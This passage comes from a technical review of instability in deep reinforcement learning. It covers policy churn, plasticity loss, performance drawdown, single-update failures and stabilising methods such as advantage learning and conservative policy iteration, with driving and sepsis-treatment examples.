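The gains were less consistent elsewhere. Penalising value churn improved two other actor-critic methods only slightly. In offline learning on six maze tasks, each version of CHAIN raised the average score on five and lowered it on one, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The best λ also depended on the task. For PPO, it was 5,000 for Ant and 50 for the other tasks in the same group, so Tang and Berseth added a rule that adjusts it automatically.

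The two sets of findings are compatible. CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it, and Schaul and colleagues found that a small fraction of normal churn provides most of the exploration benefit. The MinAtar agents also depended less on churn to explore, because they kept taking random actions 10% of the time, compared with 1% for Schaul and colleagues' DoubleDQN. A strong churn penalty could do more harm to an agent with little other exploration.

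### Learning from another agent's data

The effects of wrong estimates outside the data can build up over millions of updates. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this by training pairs of DoubleDQN agents. The active agent played an Atari game and learned from its own data. The passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order, but played only during testing. The two networks differed only in their random starting parameters.

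Across 57 games, the passive agents generally did much worse than the active agents. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

The difference comes from actions that rarely appear in the data. The active agent mostly takes its own preferred actions, so both networks learn similar values for those, but their estimates for other actions agree less. If the active agent overrates one of these other actions, it tries the action and trains on the poor result, whereas the data may never correct the same mistake in the passive agent.

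In a second experiment, the passive agent started as an identical copy of a trained agent. The researchers froze the original and let it keep playing, while the passive agent trained on the new data. The passive agent began with a good policy and learned from data that the same policy had generated, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

Further training on new data did cause the decline here, because the policy would have stayed good if the researchers had stopped training it. But the problem was what the data covered rather than how much there was. More updates per transition made the passive agent worse, which rules out too little training as the cause. A larger replay buffer mostly delayed the decline. The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent took more random actions, which added evidence about alternative actions.

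Bootstrapping can amplify the tandem effect, but the effect doesn't depend on it. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent targets from the active agent's network, it no longer overestimated values relative to that network, but most of the performance gap remained. The performance of copies of a trained agent collapsed even when they learned from complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets. Their estimates were accurate for actions common in the data but poor for rare ones, and acting greedily on the poor estimates was enough to ruin the policy.

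The network's ability to generalise matters more. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer with the active agent, and trained only that last, linear layer, it performed as well as the active agent. In small control tasks, the gap between the two agents grew with deeper networks and shrank with wider ones. Schaul and colleagues later suggested that churn partly explains why the passive agent does worse, since an update on 32 transitions can change decisions throughout the game and the passive agent has no experience of its own to correct the bad changes.

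When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. For a driving policy, the equivalent would be data on what happens when that policy makes mistakes, and another million kilometres of recordings from a good driver might contain very few such mistakes.

### How new data can make a network forget

An agent that gathers its own data can still lose old skills when those data change. Suppose the car drives through a dry summer. At ten decisions per second, a replay buffer of a million transitions holds about 28 hours of driving. After 28 dry hours, the buffer contains no transitions from rain, but every update can still change the car's estimates for rain.

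Suppose the car in the earlier example trains only on the dry-road lane change until the estimate for that action rises from 8 to 10, and the gradients stay the same. The estimate for changing lane in the rain then rises from 9.6 to 10.8. The training loss does not measure this change because it includes no data from the rain.

The network could have raised its dry-road estimate by 2 without changing its rain estimate, by lowering its first parameter by 2 and raising its second by 2. If the batches included rain examples, training would move towards such a solution. The network forgets here because of the mix of data it trains on, even though it has enough parameters to represent both estimates.

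Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. The new data cause the decline by generating updates that overwrite the old estimates. More data from both conditions would help prevent it, but more data from dry roads alone would not.

### Early overfitting and the primacy bias

Besides forgetting what it has learned, an agent can become worse at learning. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and his collaborators called it "primacy bias" when early training in reinforcement learning harms later learning. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) summarises the proposed explanation, which is that overfitting to its first experiences makes it harder for the network to learn from later ones.

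Suppose a car makes thousands of updates on its first hour of driving, all on empty roads. Its network may fit that hour so closely that later traffic data change its policy very slowly. The car also keeps choosing routes with the policy it learned in that hour, so its next data may be poor too.

According to Tang and Berseth's review of this work, the loss of learning ability can become severe and end in collapse when the ratio of updates to data is high. A high ratio saves data, but it can later stop the agent from benefiting from the data it collects.

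Resetting some or all of the network's parameters is a simple remedy, and Tang and colleagues report that it works especially well when data are scarce. If a fresh network learns well from the same replay buffer, the stored data must have been good enough. In the primacy bias, too many updates on a small early sample cause the damage, and later data fail to repair it.

### Why networks lose the ability to learn

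Long training on a sequence of tasks can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network loses its ability to learn even if no single early period did the damage. Tang and colleagues identify it by comparing the agent on each new task with one that has good plasticity, such as a newly initialised network. If the older network falls further behind with each task, the cause must be its parameters, since both networks have the same opportunity to learn.

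The clearest evidence of plasticity loss comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a sequence of thousands of ImageNet classification tasks. Under standard training, the networks suffered severe loss of plasticity, even though classification involves neither self-generated data nor bootstrapped targets. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a small share of the network's least useful units with new ones. It prevented the loss in their classification experiments, but the 2023 version tested it on reinforcement learning only in a preliminary experiment. The group published a later version in *Nature* in 2024.

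Reinforcement learning creates similar conditions even on a single task, because the agent's data and targets keep changing. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists loss of plasticity as one reason deep reinforcement learning is unstable and sensitive to its settings.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that two value-based agents, DQN and its successor Rainbow, lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data, when the environment kept changing. By the end, only a tiny fraction of the units in their networks were active. The units were ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A ReLU that outputs zero for every state passes back no gradient, so ordinary training can't reactivate it. Replacing the ReLUs with CReLUs, which respond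 to both positive and negative inputs, reduced the loss of plasticity. But the agents still forgot earlier tasks, so they could not make good use of what they had learned before.

Methods that learn a policy directly can also lose plasticity. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found widespread plasticity loss in on-policy agents when the environment changed. Several remedies from other settings failed, and some performed worse than no remedy. A group of methods that the researchers call regenerative helped consistently, including in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which exploration is difficult.

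More data contribute to loss of plasticity when they keep changing what the network has to fit and the network trains on every change. Later data then fail to improve the network because it can no longer learn well from them, although a new network can.

### Churn and loss of plasticity

Tang and colleagues' 2025 study connects these slow failures to the changes in a single update. It examines the neural tangent kernel matrix, which contains the dot product of the gradients for every pair of inputs. For the two lane-change estimates in the rain example, the rows of this matrix are (5, 3) and (3, 2). Its rank is the number of independent ways a small step can adjust the estimates. Here the rank is 2, so the network can correct the dry-road estimate without changing the one for rain.

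Suppose training changes the rain gradient from (1, 1, 0) to (0.5, 1, 0), which is half the dry-road gradient. The rank falls to 1, and any small step that raises the dry-road estimate by 2 now raises the rain estimate by 1. Transitions from both conditions no longer help the network separate them, because no small change to its parameters can move one estimate without moving the other. The loss of rank therefore makes updates spread further and new information harder to learn.

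In Tang and colleagues' experiments, rank fell and churn rose as networks lost plasticity. They adapted CHAIN to continual learning and tested this version, C-CHAIN, in 24 environments with changing tasks. It improved performance and outperformed related methods in most of them. They attribute this to the penalty, which makes gradients for different inputs less alike and adjusts the size of the ordinary learning step.

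The improvement is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone, because the researchers intervened on churn. But C-CHAIN also changes how fast the network learns, so part of the gain could come from better step sizes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the causes of plasticity loss remain largely unknown.

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, also links plasticity loss to churn and falling rank, but proposes changing the network instead of the training loss. Its InterpLayers combine a fixed pathway with a learnable one, and the input determines how much each contributes. The fixed pathway has no parameters to train, so part of each layer's computation stays stable when the data change.

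Value-based agents do not always lose plasticity severely. In *Forager* (2026), a test environment where agents see only part of their surroundings and tasks change over time, DQN showed no severe loss. Remedies for plasticity loss mostly helped it adapt faster after a task changed. PPO did lose plasticity, but a penalty that pulls the parameters towards their starting values prevented the loss completely. All the agents, including the basic ones, used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer and appears to help networks stay plastic. The original DQN did not have layer normalisation, so DQN's better result here may depend partly on it.

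## How far performance falls between successive policies

Much policy churn does not affect the return, but even a small change can greatly reduce it if it alters the one decision on which a whole episode depends. Engineers therefore also need to measure how far the return drops from one policy to the next.

### How to measure a drop

Suppose engineers train a driving policy three times with the same algorithm, and only the random seed differs. They test each run at five checkpoints and get these returns:

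| Checkpoint | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 150 | 250 |
| 3 | 150 | 500 | 400 | 350 |
| 4 | 600 | 300 | 600 | 500 |
| 5 | 700 | 700 | 400 | 600 |

The average rises at every checkpoint, yet every run loses at least 200 points at some stage.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measures that keep such drops visible:

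- Drawdown is the gap between the current return and the highest return so far in the same run. For run A at checkpoint 3, it is 250 points.
- Dispersion across time is the spread of the changes from one checkpoint to the next. Chan and colleagues use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.
- Dispersion across runs is the same kind of spread, taken between runs at the same point in training.
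- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. It can summarise the deepest drawdowns within a run or the final returns of the worst runs. In the table, the final returns average 600, but the worst third averages 400.

These measures can give conflicting results. A run that loses exactly 50 points at every checkpoint has zero dispersion across time, because all its changes are equal, but after five such losses its drawdown is 250.

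Noisy tests also inflate drawdown. Suppose a policy never changes and its true return is 500, but each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 50. After 100 tests, the highest result is about 625 on average, so the policy appears to have lost about 125 points. The maximum of noisy Q-values is too high for the same reason. More frequent testing makes the apparent loss larger, and Chan and colleagues advise against comparing drawdowns between runs with different testing schedules.

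Drawdown and dispersion across time measure variation within a run, which matters most for online adaptation because a car that learns in service drives with every policy in the sequence, including the bad ones. Dispersion across runs matters for retraining. Engineers who train a new policy from scratch and release only the final version never expose anyone to run A's drop at checkpoint 3, but they might get run C instead of run A.

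A drop during online adaptation also matters less if the run recovers, and many drops may be temporary. Chan and colleagues describe training curves as an accumulation of shocks, which would mean that a run doesn't tend to make up for a loss. Their evidence for this is weak, because their statistical test rejected that description for 72% of their Atari runs.

Chan and colleagues also found that average performance is a poor guide to stability. On simulated control tasks, the actor-critic methods SAC and TD3 reached similar median returns, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. On Atari games, Rainbow had a higher median score than IQN, another descendant of DQN, but did worse on many of the reliability measures.

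### What one more update can do

Thousands of updates may separate two checkpoints, so a drop between them could build up slowly or happen all at once. Rahn, D’Oro and colleagues examined single updates in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023). They trained simulated robots to run, walk and hop with PPO, TD3 and SAC. The critics in TD3 and SAC learn Q-values from bootstrapped targets, as DQN does. The researchers saved ten policies from each of 20 runs per method, 600 in total.

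They then made 1,000 separate updates to each policy, each starting from the same saved parameters but using a different batch of data. After each update, they ran the new policy for 1,000 steps. The simulator and the policy were deterministic, and the robot always started in the same state, so only the choice of batch could change the return.

Rahn and colleagues counted an update as a failure if the new return was less than half the most common return among the 1,000. Many policies failed this way, in up to roughly 10% of updates. Policies with similar average returns could differ greatly in how often they failed. One hopping robot had a curved, unstable gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update. Another hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and updates barely affected it.

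To see how the failures happened, the researchers selected TD3 policies prone to them and compared successful and failing attempts by updated versions of the same policy. The successful and failing attempts usually collected reward at almost exactly the same rate until the failing robot made a sudden misstep. The walking robot then fell, ending the episode. The running robot got stuck in a position that earned almost nothing, although it sometimes recovered. The update had not made the gait worse throughout, so a short test that ended before the misstep would have shown no difference.

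Because these returns come from a single starting state, they can exaggerate the loss in average return. If an update halves the return from one starting state in ten and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls by only 5%. Rahn and colleagues found similar failures from other states in two tasks, but this doesn't establish that one update causes failures from many states at once.

Even occasional failures matter for a robot that learns while deployed. If it updates its policy once a minute and 10% of updates produce a failing policy, it spends about six minutes of every hour running one. Engineers who train offline can test a policy before release and discard it if it fails.

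Rahn and colleagues also tried to steer TD3 towards more stable policies. Before accepting an update, their procedure sampled further updates from the proposed policy and averaged the worst 10% of the resulting returns. It rejected the proposal if this average was too far below the same average for the current policy. Over 40 updates, this reduced the rate of failures more than ordinary TD3 training. The procedure needs many test runs of policies that may fail, which is acceptable in a simulator but could damage a real robot.

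Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a cheaper way to stabilise PPO. Their critic predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of just its average. Training then reduces the estimated advantage of actions, meaning how much better they are than expected, in states where this distribution has a high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are:

adjusted advantage = advantage − w × kurtosis

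where w sets the strength of the penalty. They trained each method on four simulated robots, with ten runs per task. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one further update:

| Task | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty narrowed the spread by about 75% in Hopper and Walker2D at similar average returns, but widened it by 56% in HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that PPO is unstable when its critic's values don't track the returns of the updated policies. HalfCheetah fits this explanation, since its critic tracked returns best. But poor tracking is at most part of the explanation, because the penalty helped far more in Hopper than in Ant, even though the correlation between values and returns was almost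 the same in both (0.50 in Hopper and 0.49 in Ant).

### The best policy in a run and the one engineers keep

A drop late in training does less harm if engineers keep an earlier, better policy. Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how often common practice results in keeping one. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 runs per task, and tested every policy from the same 500 starting states to make comparisons within a run more precise.

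They defined the degradation at a given point in training as

(best return so far − current return) / (best return so far − average return so far)

If the current return is below the average so far, the formula uses the current return instead of the average. Degradation is 0 when the current policy is the best yet, and 1 when its return is at or below the average. Median degradation ranged from 0.02 for a simulated lunar lander to 0.44 for the two-legged Walker2d.

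Degradation is the drop from the best return so far, divided by the gap between the best and average returns. If the best return is 1,000 and the average is 600, a current return of 824 gives a degradation of 0.44, even though the policy has lost only 17.6% of the best return. The median degradation was below 0.5 in 18 of the 21 combinations of task and training phase, and the highest values mostly came early in training.

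Echevarrieta and colleagues then compared three rules for choosing which policy to keep:

- The first rule keeps the last policy, which is the default in many software libraries.
- The second keeps the policy with the best average return over the 50 most recent training episodes. Several policies may have contributed to those episodes, so a good score can belong partly to an earlier policy.
- The third periodically pauses training, tests the current policy on five separate episodes and keeps the best policy it has tested. The tests add about 20% to the amount of interaction.

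Each choice received a score from 0, for the worst return so far, to 1, for the best. The third rule tests policies separately, which takes extra interaction, so its choice was compared with the best policy that training could have found using that interaction. The median score was at least 0.75 in 61 of 63 combinations of rule, task and phase. The third rule reached that level every time, and the other two each missed it once.

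The typical gap was therefore modest, although a score of 0.75 is still below the best return by a quarter of the range between the worst and best. Medians also don't show the worst runs, which matter more when a failure can injure someone. The advantage of choosing a policy through separate tests grew with the size of the drop. Excluding ties, the policy chosen this way outperformed the last one in 66% of comparisons when degradation was below 0.25, 95% when it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and all of them when it was higher.

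### Drops in methods that don't choose the highest Q-value

PPO adjusts action probabilities directly, so the drops that Echevarrieta and colleagues measured can't come from a greedy switch between two Q-values. The earlier *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that some PPO updates moved the policy in a direction that lowered its true reward, even when the researchers used many samples. PPO improves a substitute objective calculated from recent data, and a more precise step on that objective can still reduce the return.

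PPO does have a critic, however. Behavior cloning only imitates an expert, so it has no critic, rewards or bootstrapped targets. It also has no feedback between the learner's policy and its training data, because the expert generates all the examples. If performance still swings up and down, none of these is necessary for the swings.

In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert and made the task as easy as they could. The expert was a network trained with SAC, and the standard dataset held 1,000 of its trajectories, each 1,000 steps long. The simulator and the expert were deterministic apart from the random starting state, and the imitator's network could represent the expert's policy. On a simulated walking task, the imitation error on held-out data fell smoothly during training, but the reward swung widely, even between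 consecutive updates.

The cause is feedback between the robot's actions and its later states. If a difference in tilt grows by 5% at every step, 0.001 degrees becomes about 17 degrees after 200 steps. The imitation error measures how far each action is from the expert's in states the expert visited, so it doesn't include this growth. An engineer who monitored only that error couldn't tell the policies that walk from those that fall.

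The swings in reward continued even when Block and colleagues supplied fresh expert trajectories at every training step, so that the learner never reused an example. Larger networks, different architectures and standard regularisation did not remove them either. Much larger batches and rapidly shrinking step sizes reduced the swings by making each update less noisy, but required more computation. The most practical remedy was to test a running average of the network's recent parameters instead of the latest ones, which stabilised the reward across many tasks and architectures.

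Rahn and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they cloned their TD3 policies. On average, one more update caused failures in the clones about as often as in the originals. But a clone of a fragile policy wasn't always fragile. The correlation between the failure rates of originals and clones was 0.98 for the running robot but only 0.22 for the walking robot, so the data a policy learns from don't fully determine how sensitive it is to updates.

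### Are drops larger in value-based methods?

These studies don't settle whether value-based methods suffer larger drops than other methods. Chan and colleagues ranked four versions of DQN against each other on Atari games, and policy-gradient and actor-critic methods separately on robot control. Rahn and colleagues found that single updates caused large changes in return on four Atari games, but they used PPO for those games, not DQN. In their robot tasks, PPO and the methods with Q-value critics all produced policies that could fail after one update.

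The training method seems to matter. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far researchers could move a policy's parameters at random before it failed at its task. Policies from evolution strategies, which train by testing randomly altered copies of a network, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on how the researchers defined failure. The comparison doesn't cover DQN, but it suggests that instability doesn't depend only on the task.

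Value-based methods do have additional ways to fail. On one of Young and Sutton's small problems, Q-learning never stopped switching between two routes, while actor-critic methods settled on a mixture of both. Comparing the size of the drops fairly would require running DQN and PPO on the same tasks, with similar average returns and the same testing schedule.

### Different treatments from the same medical records

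Retraining from scratch can produce a policy that behaves differently even if its average return is similar. Rahn and colleagues investigated this by testing networks whose parameters lay on the straight line between those of two trained policies. When both policies came from the same run, the return almost never collapsed between them, even if they were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. When they came from different runs, it often fell below 10% of the weaker policy's return. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specializes in its own family of behaviors. Further training would then tend to keep a policy in the same family, while a new run could end up in another.

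*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) tested how sensitive learned policies for treating sepsis are to choices made during training. Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail, and doctors treat the resulting drop in blood pressure with fluids and with drugs called vasopressors. The study used a dueling double DQN, which combines double Q-learning with a network that estimates the value of a state separately from the relative merit of each action.

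The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. The learned policies consistently differed from the doctors' treatment, but they also differed from each other, especially in how often they recommended particular doses of vasopressors. Two other choices made the effect of the seed larger:

- When the researchers rewarded long-term results instead of short-term ones, the frequency of each recommended treatment varied much more across five runs.
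- When they left earlier treatments out of the patient's state, the estimated value of the policy became highly sensitive to the seed.

The Q-values themselves were similar across seeds. Small action gaps could explain this, in which case the treatments might be about equally good. But the estimates could also agree and still be wrong, and doctors can't safely try each policy on patients to find out. Researchers use off-policy evaluation, which uses records of doctors' past decisions to estimate what a policy would have achieved.

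Later estimates also depend heavily on how researchers set up the problem. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* reports estimated death rates of 11.3% to 17.2% for policies trained with seven different rewards, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. The choice of reward alone could therefore make the learned policy appear better or worse than current care. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, argue that most value-based methods can't estimate the target values precisely and are less safe than clinical experts, so they built clinicians' knowledge into the decisions.

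Results can be more consistent across seeds. *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024), which combines a transformer network with a classifier that predicts death, reports little variation across five runs. Its average estimated death rate was 2.29% when the researchers evaluated treatment step by step and 0.11% when they evaluated complete trajectories. These estimates for the same model differ by a factor of about 20, so consistency between runs doesn't make them reliable.

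Researchers continue to propose dueling double DQN for sepsis. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) used three off-policy methods, and each estimated a higher return for the proposed policy than for clinicians. One method gave 9.18 for the policy and 8.60 for the clinicians. All three estimates came from past patient records, and the researchers call for further validation in simulations or with new patients.

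## Learning rules that limit how much the policy changes

Researchers have tried to make policies reverse their decisions less often by changing how the learner estimates values, moving the policy only part of the way towards the greedy one, and making updates less noisy. Most of these methods delay changes that fix errors as well as changes that introduce them.

### Widening the action gap

Leemon Baird's advantage learning lowers the target of every action that currently looks worse than the best one:

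r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − β [max_b Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

The first two terms are the ordinary Q-learning target. The bracket is the difference in estimated value between the best action in the current state and action *a*, and β (0 ≤ β < 1) sets the fraction of that difference to subtract. For the best action the bracket is zero, so its target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

Suppose a car makes one choice and the episode ends. Staying in lane returns 10 and changing lanes returns 9.9. Ordinary Q-learning learns a gap of 0.1 between the two values. Under advantage learning, the gap G settles where G = 0.1 + βG, so G = 0.1/(1 − β). When β is 0.9, the gap is 1, and the estimate for changing lanes settles at 9 instead of 9.9. If training on other roads then raises that estimate by 0.6, the car still stays in lane.

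Bellemare and colleagues proved that advantage learning still finds an optimal policy when the Q-values are in a table. They also proposed the consistent Bellman operator, which changes the update for actions that leave the agent in the same state. For these actions, the ordinary target uses the value of the best next action, while theirs uses the value of repeating the same action. Suppose each decision to stay behind a truck loses 0.1 points and changes nothing else, while changing lane loses nothing. With γ at 0.99, the gap between the two actions' Q-values is 0.1 under the ordinary update. Under the consistent operator it is 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10, because the operator counts the loss from staying behind the truck forever.

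Later work still evaluates such updates by whether they preserve the optimal policy and widen the gap. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) applies both criteria to an update that includes the advantage term directly.

A wider gap makes the current ranking slower to change, even when that ranking is wrong. Suppose early data overestimate the return from changing lane as 10.1. With β at 0.9, the estimate for staying settles at 9.1. New data then correct the return from changing lane to 9.9. With a step size of 1, ordinary Q-learning switches to staying after one update, but advantage learning needs seven.

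The optimality proof covers only the policy that learning eventually reaches, so policies can still get worse along the way. It also assumes that values are stored in separate table entries, which a neural network doesn't have.

### Averaging estimates and slowing targets

Averaged-DQN, which Oron Anschel, Nir Baram and Nahum Shimkin proposed in 2017, averages the Q-values of several past copies of the network. If ten copies had independent errors of equal size, averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 68%. But successive copies share most of their training. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the reduction would be only 9%. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the copies share, such as the effect of a crash missing from the data, and older copies make the average slower to reflect new evidence.

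Engineers can also refresh DQN's target network less often, which gives the current network more time to fit fixed targets but slows learning about distant rewards. With one-step targets and a table of values, information about a reward moves back one state per refresh. With a refresh every 7,500 updates, a reward 100 steps away takes about 750,000 updates to affect the first decision. A neural network may spread the information faster by generalising.

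Updating the target network slowly does not stop the policy from changing, because the agent chooses its actions using the current network. Even the DoubleDQN agent that changed 9% of its greedy actions in one update had a target network.

### Controlled bootstrapping

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a feedback loop that can inflate the estimate of an action that has just earned a reward. A Q-network usually has a separate output for each action, so training on one action mostly changes the estimates for that action in similar states. Suppose a car earns 1 point for changing lane. The update raises the estimate for changing lane in that state and in the similar state that follows. The target uses the highest estimate in the following state, which now tends to be the one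 for changing lane, so the target rises further. If the learner keeps replaying this transition, the estimate can climb towards 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, even if the car can earn the point only once.

Chen and colleagues counted how often the best next action in a target matched the action just taken. The Atari game Alien has 18 actions, so unrelated choices would match in about 1.8 of the 32 transitions in a batch. The counts were consistently higher, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because an action that was good a moment ago is often still good.

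Their remedy is to forbid the target from using the same action again after a positive reward. This breaks the loop, but it can also underrate a plan that repeats a good action. Suppose holding a lane earns 1 point per step, while braking earns nothing and lets the car resume afterwards. With γ at 0.9, holding the lane forever is worth 10. Under the rule, the targets are calculated as if the car brakes at every second step, so the estimate settles at 5.26. The car would then choose another road worth 7 over holding the lane.

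In a test on four games, the rule clearly improved scores only in Alien. In some of the other games, the agent did as well or slightly better without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that inflated estimates do more harm in Alien because its rewards are frequent, and that some inflation may strengthen a weak learning signal when rewards are rare.

The full method also applies double Q-learning across several networks, and the agent acts on their average. This addresses the noise in greedy choices more directly, and larger ensembles did better in most cases. The largest had 16 networks, which multiplies the computation needed for training.

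On Atari-100K, a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of interaction in each of 26 games, the full method had a median score of 1.045, where 1 is human level. The best earlier method in the comparison, BBF, had a lower median (0.917) but a higher mean (2.247, against 1.799). These final scores don't show that the policy changed less often during training. Extra training also didn't reliably help the method. Raising the number of updates per step to four helped in Alien and Amidar, but eight made performance worse in some games, and Breakout did best with few updates.

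### Conservative policy iteration

Instead of changing the Q-values, a learner can move only part of the way towards the greedy policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes the current policy π with a proposed policy π′:

π_new(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π′(a | s)

At each decision, the agent follows the proposed policy π′ with probability α and the current policy otherwise. In practice, π′ is usually approximately greedy.

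The guarantee depends on the policy advantage A. This is how much better the proposed policy's actions are than the current policy's, on average over the states that the current policy visits. Let *m* be the largest such difference in any single state, whether positive or negative. The return then rises by at least

[α / (1 − γ)] × [A − 2αγm / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

The first term is the gain the agent would get if it kept visiting the same states. The second accounts for the harm that can result when a new action leads the agent to states where the proposed policy performs badly. With a small α, the agent rarely takes a second new action soon after the first, so the gain outweighs the possible harm. The proposed policy can therefore improve the mixture even if it is wrong in some states.

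Kakade and Langford scale values by 1 − γ, so returns lie between 0 and the largest possible reward R. They show that a step of

α = (1 − γ)A / (4R)

raises the return by at least A²/(8R). Suppose R is 1, γ is 0.99 and A is 0.01. Then α is 0.000025, so the car follows the new policy in one decision out of 40,000. At ten decisions per second, that is about once every 67 minutes. The guaranteed gain is 0.0000125, so raising the return from 0.5 to 0.6 could take 8,000 updates.

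The learner also has to estimate A, and doing so to within 0.005 with 95% confidence takes about 1.2 million trajectories when there are two actions, according to the paper's sampling bound. To keep an exact mixture, the learner has to store every policy it has adopted, which would be 8,000 policies in this example.

Larger steps may be safe in practice, because the calculation assumes the worst case. If engineers knew that *m* was at most 0.05, any α below about 0.0011 would guarantee a gain. A full greedy step (α = 1) would still have no useful guarantee, because the bound permits a loss of 8.9 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1.

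The theorem guarantees improvement from starting states that the engineers choose, and they must be able to restart the agent there. Kakade and Langford recommend a wide spread of starting states, so that the agent learns about situations it would seldom reach on its own. But they acknowledge that the return from ordinary starting states may not rise at every update. A driving policy could improve on a varied set of simulated situations and get worse on everyday trips. Engineers also could not restart a real car in the middle of a dangerous situation.

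*Safe Policy Iteration* explains why small policy changes help. One policy's Q-values predict another policy's performance well when both visit similar states, as similar policies usually do. The Q-value estimates for the first policy must still be good.

Researchers disagree about how accurate these estimates must be. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, argue that conservative policy iteration needs accurate values for every state and action, which a network can't provide. The original theorem needs only an accurate average from sampled returns. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) notes that its method needs estimates only in states that the agent visits, although both methods may fail to improve the policy if the errors are very large. The objection in *Reliable Critics* is stronger against deep learning versions that estimate A with a bootstrapped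 critic instead of fresh returns. If the critic overrates the proposed policy, A can look positive when it is negative, and then even a tiny step toward that policy makes the current one worse.

### Raising a lower bound on the return

Eshwar and colleagues keep the full greedy step and restrict the value estimates instead. Their method, Reliable Policy Iteration, looks for new estimates *f* that meet two conditions for every state and action:

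- The new estimate is at least as high as the old one.
- It is no higher than the expected one-step target for the current policy, calculated from *f* itself.

Among the estimates that qualify, the method chooses those furthest from the old estimates. The second condition ensures that no estimate exceeds the true Q-value. If *f* is no higher than its one-step target, it is also no higher than its two-step target and, by repeating this step, no higher than the complete return.

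The estimates therefore form a lower bound on the return, and this bound never falls, even with function approximation. The return itself can still fall. For example, if the bound is 5, the method can replace a policy that returns 9 with one that returns 6.

The higher the bound, the more useful it is. A safe starting estimate assumes the worst possible reward at every step. For a car with a worst reward of −1,000 and γ at 0.99, that estimate is −100,000. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bound will rise from there, because the approximator may be unable to represent higher estimates that meet both conditions.

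Engineers can't check the conditions for every state a car might meet. The practical version only penalises the network for breaking them, so the theorem no longer guarantees the result. Eshwar and colleagues report that in their experiments the estimates stayed below the true values and the agents matched or beat the alternatives. Their tasks included managing an inventory and balancing a pole, which are far simpler than driving.

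### Staying close to the previous policy

Other methods penalise each new policy for differing from a reference policy. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for action probabilities *p* and *q* is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If λ sets the strength of the penalty, the new policy has the form

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

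where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference is the previous policy, which changes lane half the time, and λ is 1. If the estimate for changing lane is 0.2 higher than the estimate for staying, the new probability of changing lane is 55%. A greedy policy would change lane 100% of the time. If the next update reverses the estimates, the probability returns to 50%. Ten updates in a row that favor changing lane by 0.2 would raise it to 88%.

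The policy thus depends on the sum of all past Q-values. In 2020, Nino Vieillard and his collaborators showed that a bound on the policy's loss likewise depends on the average error over all updates, so errors with opposite signs cancel.

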